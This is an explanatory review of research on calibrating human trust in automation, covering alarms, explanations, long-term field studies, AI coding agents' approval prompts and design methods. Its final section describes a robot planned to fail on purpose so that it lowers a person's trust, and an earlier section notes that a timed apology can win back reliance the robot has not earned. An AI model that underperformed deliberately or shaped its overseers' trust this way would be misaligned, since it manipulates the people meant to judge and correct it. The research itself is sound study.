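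Explaining an error justifies more trust if it helps the operator foresee the next one. For example, an operator who knows that an aid mistakes bushes for people can search pictures with bushes carefully and follow the aid on the rest. But if the operator is told only that the aid sometimes confuses patterns of light and shade, which every picture contains, they still cannot tell which answers are wrong. If their trust rises anyway, the explanation has made the errors seem more acceptable without making them easier to avoid.

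The explanation in the Ulm experiment was, at least in principle, the more useful kind, because a driver can see a large white truck. The researchers measured trust, not whether drivers became more careful near trucks, so it is unclear whether anyone used the information this way.

Explanations after the event may have less effect on trust. In *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) gave some of their 40 drivers an explanation after each takeover request. These drivers felt they understood the system better, but they did not trust it measurably more than drivers who received no explanation. There may have been little trust to restore, because the takeover request had already shown drivers that the car could detect its limit in time, whereas Dzindolet and colleagues' students had seen plain errors.

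An explanation can also be wrong, because the engineer may not know what caused the fault. If the engineer blames glare but the real cause is a software bug, drivers may watch out for white trucks and relax everywhere else.

### Apologies and promises

In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested whether a robot could restore trust after an error by apologising or promising to do better, without explaining the error. In a virtual office, a robot guided each of 319 people badly, and each person then had to choose whether to follow it again in an emergency. An apology or a promise restored trust when the robot gave it while asking the person to follow it in the emergency, but not when the robot gave it straight after its mistake. Giving people an additional reason to trust the robot also worked only at that later point.

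A message may work better just before a decision because people still have it in mind. Right after the mistake, they have nothing to decide and may still be annoyed. This seems to suggest waiting until the operator next has to choose whether to rely on the machine. But an apology does not improve a robot's navigation, so if its timing determines whether people follow the robot through a burning building, their choice has little to do with how well it can navigate.

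In their 2017 study of robots in a virtual maze, Robinette and colleagues found that bad guidance cut self-reported trust by 53%. Reported trust was strongly correlated with whether people chose to use the robot again (0.745). The researchers did not tell participants that each robot would perform the same in the second maze as in the first. People who abandoned a bad robot were therefore right to do so, and a well-timed apology would have harmed them by persuading them to use it again.

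A promise is more defensible when engineers have fixed a fault. Operators who have stopped using the system cannot discover the fix themselves, and telling them just before their next decision might persuade them to use it again. Robinette and colleagues' 2015 experiment suggests that this would work, although a promise would work equally well if nothing had been fixed.

### Warnings that state how likely an event is

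An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the system estimates that an event is nearly certain or only slightly likely. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed likelihood alarms, which use several levels of warning to show how probable an event is.

At one setting, the detector in the previous section caught 95 of 100 events but also gave 4,995 false alarms. It could instead give two levels of warning, a strong one when its reading is very high and a weak one when it is moderately high. With two of the thresholds from that example, 100,000 checks give the following results.

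| Signal | How often it occurs | Events present | Share with an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 158 | 58 | 37% |
| Weak warning | 4,932 | 37 | 0.75% |
| Silence | 94,910 | 5 | 0.005% |

The detector is no more accurate, but the operator now knows which warnings deserve more attention. If the operator can only act or do nothing, and the harm from each kind of error never changes, this extra information gives no advantage over a single warning with a well-chosen threshold. It helps when the operator can check a warning before acting but is sometimes too busy to do so.

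Suppose an operator loses 99 units by missing an event, and loses 0.2 units by checking a warning when free or 2 units when busy. With only one kind of warning, 1.87% of warnings are right, so a check is worth about 1.85 units on average. The operator should check warnings when free and ignore them when busy. If they are busy half the time, they will ignore about 48 of the 95 events that the detector caught. With two levels of warning, a check is worth about 36 units after a strong warning and 0.74 after a weak one. The operator should then check every strong warning, but weak ones only when free, and will ignore about 19 events.

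Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones while participants also did another task. Participants with likelihood alarms trusted the system more, complied with alarms more often, and did better at both tasks. When participants could check alarms against the underlying data, they responded to alarms more accurately with either type. Checking made them worse at their other task with ordinary alarms, but not with likelihood alarms.

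So likelihood alarms seem to improve decisions as well as compliance. If people had only become more willing to obey alarms, they would have wasted more time on false ones and probably done worse at the other task. But the benefit depends on the stated likelihood being accurate. Weak warnings can also be a problem even though most are false, because in the example above 37 real events come with one. An operator who learns that weak warnings are almost always false may stop checking them even when there is time to, and the cry-wolf effect would then return for weak warnings only.

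Warnings can also be graded by urgency. Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004), in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction*, compared collision alerts that grew stronger as the danger increased with single-level alerts. Graded alerts gave drivers a greater safety margin and led to fewer inappropriate responses to needless warnings. A mild early alert may avoid some timing problems, since it can come before the danger is certain and does not require hard braking.

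Schwarz and colleagues describe a test-track study of takeover requests. Drivers took an average of 2.3 seconds to respond to a single urgent alert when there was no danger outside the car. When the request built up in four stages, from a polite message to a red alert, they took 17 seconds, partly because the first message came with a countdown. The slower response is not necessarily worse, because drivers may have used the extra time to look at the road before taking the wheel.

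### Effects on trust and effects on behaviour

A message can change what operators do without changing how much they trust the system. In Desai and colleagues' 2013 robot experiment, feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust.

This can happen because a trust rating usually covers the system as a whole, while feedback helps the operator decide whether to rely on the system at a particular moment. An operator who takes control for 20 minutes out of every 100 might do so at random times without feedback, but during the 20 most difficult minutes with it, which is much safer. The operator might give the same trust rating in both cases, so a researcher who measured only trust would conclude that the feedback had no effect.

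A driver may trust a takeover request and obey it at once, yet still drive badly. Schwarz and colleagues found that drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds after taking the wheel before they were driving normally again. When a slow vehicle was ahead, the car gave them only 5 or 10 seconds' warning.

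## Why can long experience leave trust wrong?

Long experience corrects trust only if operators keep seeing how well the system performs. Often they don't, because they have stopped using it and miss its successes, or have stopped checking it and miss its errors. Even an attentive operator may learn little about failures that happen once in several thousand uses. Field studies of railway signallers, drivers and users of AI agents show large differences and changes in how people supervise a system, but they rarely show whether anyone's trust is right.

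### Distrust and overtrust that sustain themselves

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) presents a mathematical model of Lee and See's feedback loop, including the point that operators can judge some automation only by using it.

The simulated operator has a belief about how capable the automation is. While the automation's performance is visible, this belief moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the true capability at each step. While the performance is hidden, the belief drifts back towards the operator's first impression. Trust follows this belief with a delay, and self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own manual skill in the same way. The operator switches to automatic control when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than a threshold, and back to manual when self-confidence exceeds trust by more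 than the same threshold.

Suppose an operator runs a pump by hand with a self-confidence of 70 out of 100, and switches to the automatic controller only when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence by 10, at 80. Their first impression of the controller put both their belief about its capability and their trust at 50, but its real capability is 90. If they can judge the controller only by using it, their trust stays at 50 and they keep running the pump by hand. If the controller displays the settings it would have chosen, they can see how good it is without using it. If, at each step, their belief closes half its gap to the real capability and their trust then closes half its gap to that belief, trust passes 80 on the fourth step and the operator switches to automatic.

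The model also implies that some distrust fades. If an operator's first impression was 90 and they stopped using the controller after a fault, their trust would drift back towards 90 while they worked by hand, and they would eventually try it again. Distrust lasts if the first impression was poor or if the memory of the fault outweighs a good one. Even then, the small random variation in trust that the model includes may occasionally lead an operator to try the automation again.

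Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people running a simulated orange juice pasteuriser. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much participants used automatic control. However, every trial began with the automation switched on, so participants always saw it operate, and the researchers treated it as always observable. The comparison therefore supports the model in general but doesn't test whether distrust sustains itself.

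Overtrust can sustain itself when operators check less. Suppose an AI assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and its user checks one answer in five. Out of 100 answers, the user will find about two errors. If they assume the unchecked answers were right, the assistant will seem 98% reliable, which gives them a reason to check even less. If they then check only one answer in twenty, it will seem 99.5% reliable. The user could avoid this mistake by counting only the answers they checked, about 10% of which would still be wrong.

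Overtrust is probably more likely to end than distrust, but the events that end it do more harm. A serious error can become obvious even if nobody was checking, for example by causing a crash. When an operator has stopped using a good system, however, nothing draws attention to the successes they are missing.

### What 300 uses without a failure show

If a system fails with probability p each time, and failures are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, statisticians look for the p at which this chance is 5%:

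(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 3 ÷ n (the rule of three), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An operator who has used a system 300 times without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of running 300 times without failing, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 97% chance. Most operators of either system will therefore see no failures over those 300 uses, although one system fails ten times as often. To exclude failure rates above 1 in 10,000, an operator would need 30,000 uses without a failure, or about four years at 20 uses a day.

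The first failure after a long run of successes is also weaker evidence than it may seem. One failure in 300 uses raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The type of failure may matter more than this small increase, since it can reveal a weakness the operator did not know about.

The rule assumes that the operator would have noticed every failure. If they notice only half, 300 uses count as only 150, and the limit rises to 2%. The rule also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, so 300 good drives on dry roads provide almost no evidence of how the automation will perform in snow.

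### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Some operators never find out whether a system was right. A recruiter who follows an AI system's advice to reject an applicant won't learn how well that person would have done the job. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomised experiments to see how people decide whether to rely on a model in such cases. When people had no information about the model's performance, they relied on it more when it agreed with them more often on cases they felt confident about. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall performance. It also depended on how confident they were when they disagreed with the model.

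Judging a model by agreement can be sensible. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the person and the model make errors independently. If the person is right with probability q and the model with probability r, they agree with probability

q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r)

The table compares how often a person would agree with a 60% accurate model and an 80% accurate one.

| How often the person is right | Agreement with the 60% model | Agreement with the 80% model |
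|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | 77% |
| 60% | 52% | 56% |
| 40% | 48% | 44% |

A person who is nearly always right can easily tell a better model from a worse one by how often each agrees with them. Someone who is right 60% of the time can barely do so, and someone who is usually wrong will agree more with the worse model. It therefore makes sense for people to concentrate on cases where they are confident, but only if their confidence is justified. Those cases also tend to be easy, so agreement on them may be a poor guide to how the model handles hard ones.

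Agreement is also misleading when the model makes the same errors as the person. Suppose a person classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly. A model that gets the same 20 wrong, in the same way, always agrees with the person and can't correct any of their errors. A model that gets 20 different pictures wrong agrees with the person on only 60, but it is right on all 20 that the person gets wrong.

People seem to prefer decision aids whose errors resemble their own, even when another kind would be more useful. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared these human-like aids with aids that tended to make the opposite errors, and participants rated the human-like ones as more useful, accurate and predictable. Compared with aids that erred at random, the human-like aids had a clear advantage only in predictability.

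Operators who lack feedback may still feel their trust is well judged. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system they had used. Those who trusted their system more were more likely to believe their trust matched its performance. The survey did not measure performance, and Rehman points out that this belief may differ from actual calibration. Someone who overtrusts a system would presumably report the same belief.

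### Self-confidence competes with trust

Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators of their simulated plant tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control otherwise. Operators can therefore rely on a system too little even when their trust in it is accurate. Suppose an automatic controller succeeds 90% of the time and the operator knows this. The operator succeeds 80% of the time by hand but believes the figure is 95%. The operator will therefore choose manual control and fail twice as often as the controller would.

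Operators' self-confidence can also stay too low for years, because those who leave the automation on don't find out how well they could do without it. In simulations using Gao and Lee's model, operators' initial opinion of their own manual skill had a lasting effect on how much they used the automation, because they could observe that skill only by working manually. A poor initial opinion of the automation had little effect, since they could always see it working.

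Experience probably affects operators' self-confidence in different ways. An operator who learned the job before the automation arrived may rate their own skill highly, while one who has only supervised the automation has had little chance to build such confidence.

### When one component fails

Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, tested whether people trust automated aids individually or as a single system. Participants in a simulated flight task tracked a target while aids helped them monitor several gauges. Participants treated a perfectly reliable aid much like the unreliable one beside it, as if they had merged their trust in the two.

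When an operator has a single level of trust for two different aids, that trust has what Lee and See call low functional specificity. If one aid is 100% reliable and the other 60%, an operator who trusts both at 80% undertrusts the first by 20 points and overtrusts the second by 20. More experience won't correct either error as long as the operator keeps a single level of trust for both.

Distrusting one component because another failed is reasonable when both can fail for the same reason. If a car shows the wrong speed limit because its camera is dirty, the driver has good reason to doubt its lane-keeping, which uses the same camera, but the lane-keeping may be fine if the cause is an outdated map. Drivers usually can't see which parts share a sensor, so they may have to guess how much one failure should lower their trust in the other parts.

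### When an update changes the system

An operator may learn a system's weaknesses well, and then an update may change them. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make its users' decisions worse. This happens if the new version makes errors in cases where users have learned to rely on it.

In the earlier example, the car fails on all 10 foggy stretches out of 100, and the driver completes 9 of them by hand, for a total of 99 completed stretches. An update then fixes the fog problem but makes the car fail on 5 clear stretches where the sun is low. The car's reliability rises from 90% to 95%. But if the driver keeps taking over only in fog, they complete 9 foggy stretches and the car completes 85 clear ones, for a total of 94. Once the driver learns to take over in low sun instead, the expected total rises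 to 99.5.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. Here it is 85 out of 90, or 94%. The overall reliability figure doesn't show the 5 new failures, which are the ones the driver isn't prepared for. An update also weakens the evidence from the rule of three, because the driver may learn little about the changed parts from 300 successes with the old version.

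Users may also fail to notice an improvement. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) compared people who corrected a system's errors with people who only used it. Those who gave corrections thought the system was less accurate, regardless of how its accuracy had changed over time. They may have remembered errors better because they had to correct them. If so, the users who put the most effort into correcting a system could be the slowest to notice that it has improved.

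Recent evidence on updates comes from Claude Code, an AI agent that can edit files and run commands for programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the agent worked before it stopped or its user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these work periods grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no sudden jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that the growth doesn't come only from more capable models. Users may be carrying their trust over from one version to the next instead of testing each new one. But the figure covers a large and changing group of users, so it could rise smoothly even if many individuals changed their habits at each release.

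### Railway signallers after at least five years

Almost all the evidence so far comes from sessions of a few hours or from calculation. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied 21 British railway signallers who had each used Automatic Route Setting for at least five years. This system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late trains get priority. Signallers can switch it off, but they more often leave it running and set a particular route themselves before it does.

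A researcher watched each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded their activity every 5 seconds. Interventions took up between 1% and 19% of their time. "Quiet time", such as chatting or making tea, took up between 4% and 66%. Signallers differed widely even at the same workstation, at the same time of day and with nearly the same trains, and one chose not to use the automation at all.

After five years of use, the signallers' answers to a questionnaire also showed different levels of trust. They all agreed that the system performed well in normal conditions, and most thought it did badly during disruption, which suggests their trust had some resolution. But their overall trust was neutral on average, and three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted the system.

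Balfe and colleagues compared the 8 signallers who intervened least with the 5 who intervened most. The first group trusted the system more and were more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that in real, safety-critical work, unlike in the laboratory, understanding may matter more than reliability or competence.

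This conclusion probably goes too far. Laboratory researchers give people systems of different reliability, so they can see how reliability affects trust. The signallers all used the same system, so its actual reliability could explain little of the difference in their trust. The study suggests that understanding matters among people who share a reliable system, but it can't show that reliability matters less.

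The groups were also very small, and the researchers made 57 comparisons of single statements, about 3 of which would reach significance by chance. Nine did, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, but any one could be a fluke. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days when trains ran smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a single 90-minute session may not show how someone usually works.

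Nobody recorded whether the interventions reduced delays. A signaller who intervenes often may undertrust the system, or may see problems that others miss.

### Drivers over several weeks

Drivers' trust can settle before they have much evidence about rare failures. In Beggiato and colleagues' study of adaptive cruise control, trust levelled off after the fifth of ten drives. With 95% confidence, five drives without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45% per drive. Drivers learned more than this, because each drive gave the system many chances to fail, but they still learned very little about a failure that happens once a year.

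Drivers' attention can keep changing over weeks of using automation. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 drivers for a month. Some of the cars could control only their speed, while others could also steer within the lane. Over the month, drivers using the steering assistance became more likely to take their hands off the wheel or do something else while driving.

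Drivers' growing inattention suggests that they had come to rely on the car more, but a month of safe driving gave them little evidence that this was justified. Their inattention does not prove overtrust, since some drivers may have relaxed mainly on roads where the car performed well. To test for overtrust, researchers would have to compare drivers' attention with the car's failure rate on each type of road.

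### People who let AI agents act without approval

Programmers who use Claude Code have had a similar choice between supervising each step and letting the agent work. When Anthropic studied them, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to have every action approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

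Anthropic thinks that experienced users have moved from approving every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit this account, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone has caught an error. In a classification by the company's own model, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users may also have turned on automatic approval simply because they had found the setting.

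The increase in automatic approval could reflect calibration, habit or better tools. Anthropic's data on its own staff provides some support for calibration. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Calibrated users should intervene less as an agent improves, but interventions would also fall if a better agent gave people less to correct.

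Other data fit less well with the idea that people calibrate their trust. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If people supervised more when errors were more likely, they would probably be more involved in the complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

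Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence that users approve prompts out of habit. The company published it to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check. Users approved 97% of prompts, but this alone is weak evidence of habit because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they did not approve everything by reflex, although rejecting a plan may only mean preferring a different one.

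In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Since the command was dangerous whenever it appeared, this decline looks like habit or fatigue, not a response to lower risk.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through quickly from the start. And a decline within one session doesn't show what happens over months. Still, the low detection rate limits what users can learn from experience. If someone would notice only 13.6% of dangerous commands, then after 300 approvals without noticing a problem, they can rule out only the possibility that more than about 7% of commands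 are dangerous.

Better tools must explain some of the trend too, because a user's 750th session usually uses a newer model than their first. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and tried to separate the user's contribution from the model's. Each prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Much of this gap reflected differences in the work, but each step up a five-point expertise scale still went with 9% more actions after the researchers controlled for task type, month and model family.

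Experts also got better results. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. So users who delegate more can also get better results, and newer models don't fully explain this. However, a model rated expertise from the conversation, based on knowledge of the task rather than experience with the agent, so an accountant may count as an expert in their first session.

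The table shows two comparisons that could separate the explanations.

| Explanation | New and experienced users with the same version and the same tasks | After an update makes the agent worse at one type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Experienced users supervise less where the agent seldom fails, and more where it often does | They supervise that type of task more closely |
| Habit | Experienced users supervise less everywhere, even where the agent often fails | They hardly change how they supervise |
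| Better tools | The two groups supervise about equally | Both groups supervise that type of task more closely |

The published figures show fairly clearly that habit plays a part when users approve single commands, and better tools very probably explain part of the longer trend. It remains open whether experienced users also know better when to leave the agent alone, because the figures don't include an independent measure of how often the agent fails at each type of task and don't follow the same people over time. Researchers would need both to find out. Following the same people matters because those who distrust an agent may stop using it and drop out of the data.

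## How can automation be designed so that trust follows reliability?

Designers can show how confident a system is in each case, prompt operators who seem to use it too much or too little, and let operators experience its failures in training before real use. Each method has helped in at least one experiment, though results for confidence displays are mixed. A fair test of a design measures whether operators follow good advice and reject bad advice, because operators who trust a system more, or agree with it more often, do not always make better decisions.

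### Matching trust to capability

A good design sometimes has to lower trust. If a driver's trust in a car is 90 in fog but the car's capability in fog is only 50, a display that raises trust to 95 makes the drive more dangerous, even if the driver likes the car more because of it.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers selected from more than 1,000. It excluded papers that tried to change trust without comparing it with what the system could do. Only two of the 96 came from medicine, and the researchers noticed that many other medical papers aimed to increase trust regardless of the system's capabilities.

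Some design choices can raise trust without making a system more capable. In one experiment in the survey, people put more trust in systems that were more human-like, although another experiment found no such effect. A friendly face might happen to bring trust in an undertrusted system closer to the right level, but it would raise trust in an unreliable system just as much.

### Showing the system's confidence

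An operator who knows only a system's overall reliability can't tell which cases it handles well. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and so is the operator working alone. The operator gains nothing by always following the aid. Now suppose the aid displays its confidence, and is right in 95% of the 50 cases where its confidence is high and in 65% of the other 50. An operator who is right in 80% of each group can expect 87.5 right answers by following the aid when its confidence is high and ignoring it otherwise, with 47.5 from the high-confidence cases and 40 from the rest.

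McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of an automated aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with the aid helping them deal with ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half had continually updated information about its confidence, and they had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

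The pilots believed the aid used a neural network, but this was a cover story. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what pilots can do with useful confidence information than about how well a real system can provide it.

Later results are less consistent. Wischnewski and colleagues describe studies in which showing confidence levels or other information about uncertainty helped people calibrate their trust. They also describe one by Ribeiro and colleagues in which showing the probabilities behind a system's classifications did not help. Uncertainty displays increased people's workload in some experiments but not in others. A display may also be of little use when confidence hardly varies. If the aid in the example above were 80% reliable in every case, a perfectly accurate display would always show 80%.

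### When the stated confidence is wrong

A confidence display can do harm if the confidence it shows doesn't match the system's accuracy. Suppose an aid shows 90% confidence in each of 100 cases but is right in only 70. An operator who would get 80 right alone will follow the aid if they believe the display, and will get 10 fewer right as a result.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study how people's trust in AI changes over time. They found that even a few wrong answers with high stated confidence damaged people's trust and their results in the game, and that trust recovered very slowly. Right answers with low stated confidence caused a different kind of harm.

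In a study by Rechkemmer and colleagues, described in a survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, people who had received wrong information about a system's reliability soon disregarded it and judged the system by the performance they observed. But in another study in the survey, unreliable uncertainty cues led to overtrust. Feedback is a likely reason for such differences, because people who never learn whether an answer was right can't tell that the stated confidence was too high.

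*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of language models' answers with how accurate people thought they were. People overestimated the accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to its real accuracy.

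So designers can improve calibration just by changing how a model phrases its answers, provided that its internal confidence is informative. That experiment used older models, and newer ones may express doubt differently. Confidence figures can also go out of date. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) point out in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people have to adjust their reliance when an AI system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information. A confidence figure from last year's tests would not help them do this.

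### Prompts for overuse and underuse

A continuous display also takes up attention when the operator is already using the system sensibly. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested a system that instead monitors the operator's behavior and shows a cue only when they seem to trust it too much or too little. The 116 participants looked for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could become more or less reliable with the weather.

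To detect when an operator uses it too much or too little, an automated system has to compare its own chance of success with the operator's. Suppose a person finds 80% of potholes by hand, and the automatic inspection finds 95% in clear weather but 55% in fog. A person who leaves the automatic inspection on in fog is using it too much, and one who inspects by hand in clear weather is using it too little. In either case, the system can cue the person to reconsider which method to use.

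According to Wischnewski and colleagues, participants who received these cues did better than those who saw information about the system's performance all the time. Okamura and Yamada tested four types of cue, and each improved calibration compared with no cue.

A designer has to decide how many poor choices should trigger a cue, because a single one may be a slip. If someone picks the wrong mode at random in 20% of inspections, a rule that requires three wrong choices in a row will rarely interrupt them, since the chance that any three consecutive choices are all wrong is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But someone who overtrusts the drone will complete three inspections in fog before the cue appears. Choosing a warning threshold involves the same trade-off between unnecessary alerts and late ones.

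The method also needs good estimates of both success rates. A drone that can't detect dirt on its camera will give no cue when the dirt makes it miss potholes, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s alarm stayed silent while the ship drifted off course. People used to the cues might even take their absence as a sign that all is well. If a system can detect that it's currently unreliable, designers should ask whether it could hand the task back without waiting for the operator to make a mistake.

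*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a more recent method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator. The system predicts how likely the person is to rely on it with and without confidence information, and compares the two to decide whether to show that information. It could therefore show the information before the person's first wrong choice, and leave it out when it wouldn't affect the choice.

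### Controlling how much information operators see

A system can vary its transparency, meaning how much information it gives about each recommendation. More information can help operators spot errors, but it takes time to absorb. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a controller that estimates the operator's trust and workload to try to balance this benefit against the extra time.

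Participants in the online game searched 15 buildings per mission, about half of which contained gunmen. Before entering each building, they chose between heavy armour, which made the search take 7 seconds, and light armour, which cut it to 3. If they wore light armour and met gunmen, they lost a further 20 seconds to injury. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear. It was right 70% of the time, though participants did not know this.

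At low transparency, people saw only whether the robot had detected gunmen and which armour it recommended. At medium transparency, they also saw a bar showing how much danger its sensor had registered. At high transparency, they could also examine seven thermal images from inside the building and judge for themselves.

The armour times show why more information was useful. In light armour, a search takes an average of 3 seconds plus 20 seconds times the probability of gunmen, so it is quicker on average than a search in heavy armour only if that probability is below 20%. The table gives the average times for someone who knows only the robot's report.

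| Robot's report | Probability of gunmen | Average time in light armour | Time in heavy armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gunmen | 30% | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Gunmen | 70% | 17 seconds | 7 seconds |

Heavy armour is faster in both cases, so with low transparency, a person who understood the robot's reliability would ignore its advice to wear light armour. Thermal images could make light armour worthwhile by showing that a particular building was almost certainly empty.

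Akash and colleagues first recorded how 196 people behaved at fixed levels of transparency, then used the data to build a model in which trust and workload are each either high or low. The controller estimates trust from whether the person agrees with the robot, and workload from how long they take to decide. It then chooses how much information to show for the next building. A designer sets how heavily the controller weighs time lost through poor armour choices against time spent deciding.

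When armour choices and response time had equal weight, the controller never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to examine. It added the sensor bar in some situations, such as when trust and workload were both probably high. With 91% or 95% of the weight on armour choices, it showed the thermal images when trust was very probably high, to stop people from following a wrong recommendation.

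The researchers then tested the controllers on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people. Of the fixed levels, high transparency led to the best armour choices and the slowest decisions. All three controllers came between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The controller that put 91% of the weight on armour choices led to better but slower choices than fixed medium transparency.

This result does not show that estimating trust is worth the effort. A system that chose randomly between low and high transparency would probably also have fallen between the two fixed levels on both measures. Akash and colleagues compared their controllers only with fixed levels, so it is unclear how much better than chance the controllers were at picking the buildings where people needed more information.

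The model's measure of trust is also close to a measure of agreement. People agreed with the robot 98% of the time in the high-trust state and disagreed more than 99% of the time in the low-trust state. Someone who rejected a recommendation because a thermal image clearly showed a gunman would therefore count as having low trust, though they might only have caught an error. A controller that also used the images could distinguish low trust from a caught error.

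### Robots that plan around trust

A robot can also influence trust by choosing the order of its actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot arm that cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, a person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The pair scored points as follows.

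| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the person thinks the robot will succeed with probability p, letting it try the glass is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) points on average. Taking over scores zero, so letting the robot try is better only if p is above 75%. For the can, p must be above 67%. For a bottle, the person loses nothing by letting the robot try. A person who thinks the robot has a 70% chance of succeeding with any object should therefore stop it only when it reaches for the glass.

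Chen and colleagues asked 231 people online to do the task and rate their trust after each object, and used 222 of the responses to model how trust changes and how it affects takeovers. The robot then planned with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for making decisions when something important is hidden. Like OPTIMo, the robot kept a probability for each level of trust. It chose the action likely to earn the most points over the whole task, including any later gain from a change in trust.

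This robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The researchers compared it with a robot that ignored trust and began with the glass, because the glass was worth most. In an online experiment with 201 people, the robot that planned around trust scored significantly more points, and people took over from it 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a laboratory experiment with 20 people and a real robot, takeovers for the glass fell by 71%, and nobody took over for the can.

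The robot never failed in either experiment, so people were right to let it take the glass. But success with three plastic bottles is weak evidence that a robot can lift a wine glass, and starting with the bottles would also have encouraged people to trust a robot that was bad with glasses. Starting with easy objects is good design only if the robot can also handle the hard ones.

### Failing on purpose

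Chen and colleagues then calculated what the robot should do if it had a 90% chance of failing with the glass, in which case the person ought to take over. If the robot could not fail on purpose, its best plan was to reach for the glass first, while people's trust was still fairly low and they were most likely to stop it.

The researchers then let the robot choose to fail with any object, and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points. Under the new plan, the robot moved the can first to test the person's trust. If the person took over, the robot inferred that trust was already low and went on to the glass. If the person let it continue, it inferred that trust was high, deliberately failed with the bottles, and then reached for the glass. By then, trust should have fallen enough for the person to intervene.

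By a rough calculation, the robot's attempt at the glass is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9, or −7.8 points on average. Dropping three bottles gives up 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. If the bottles had kept their original value of 1 point each, the increase would have had to be about 38 percentage points.

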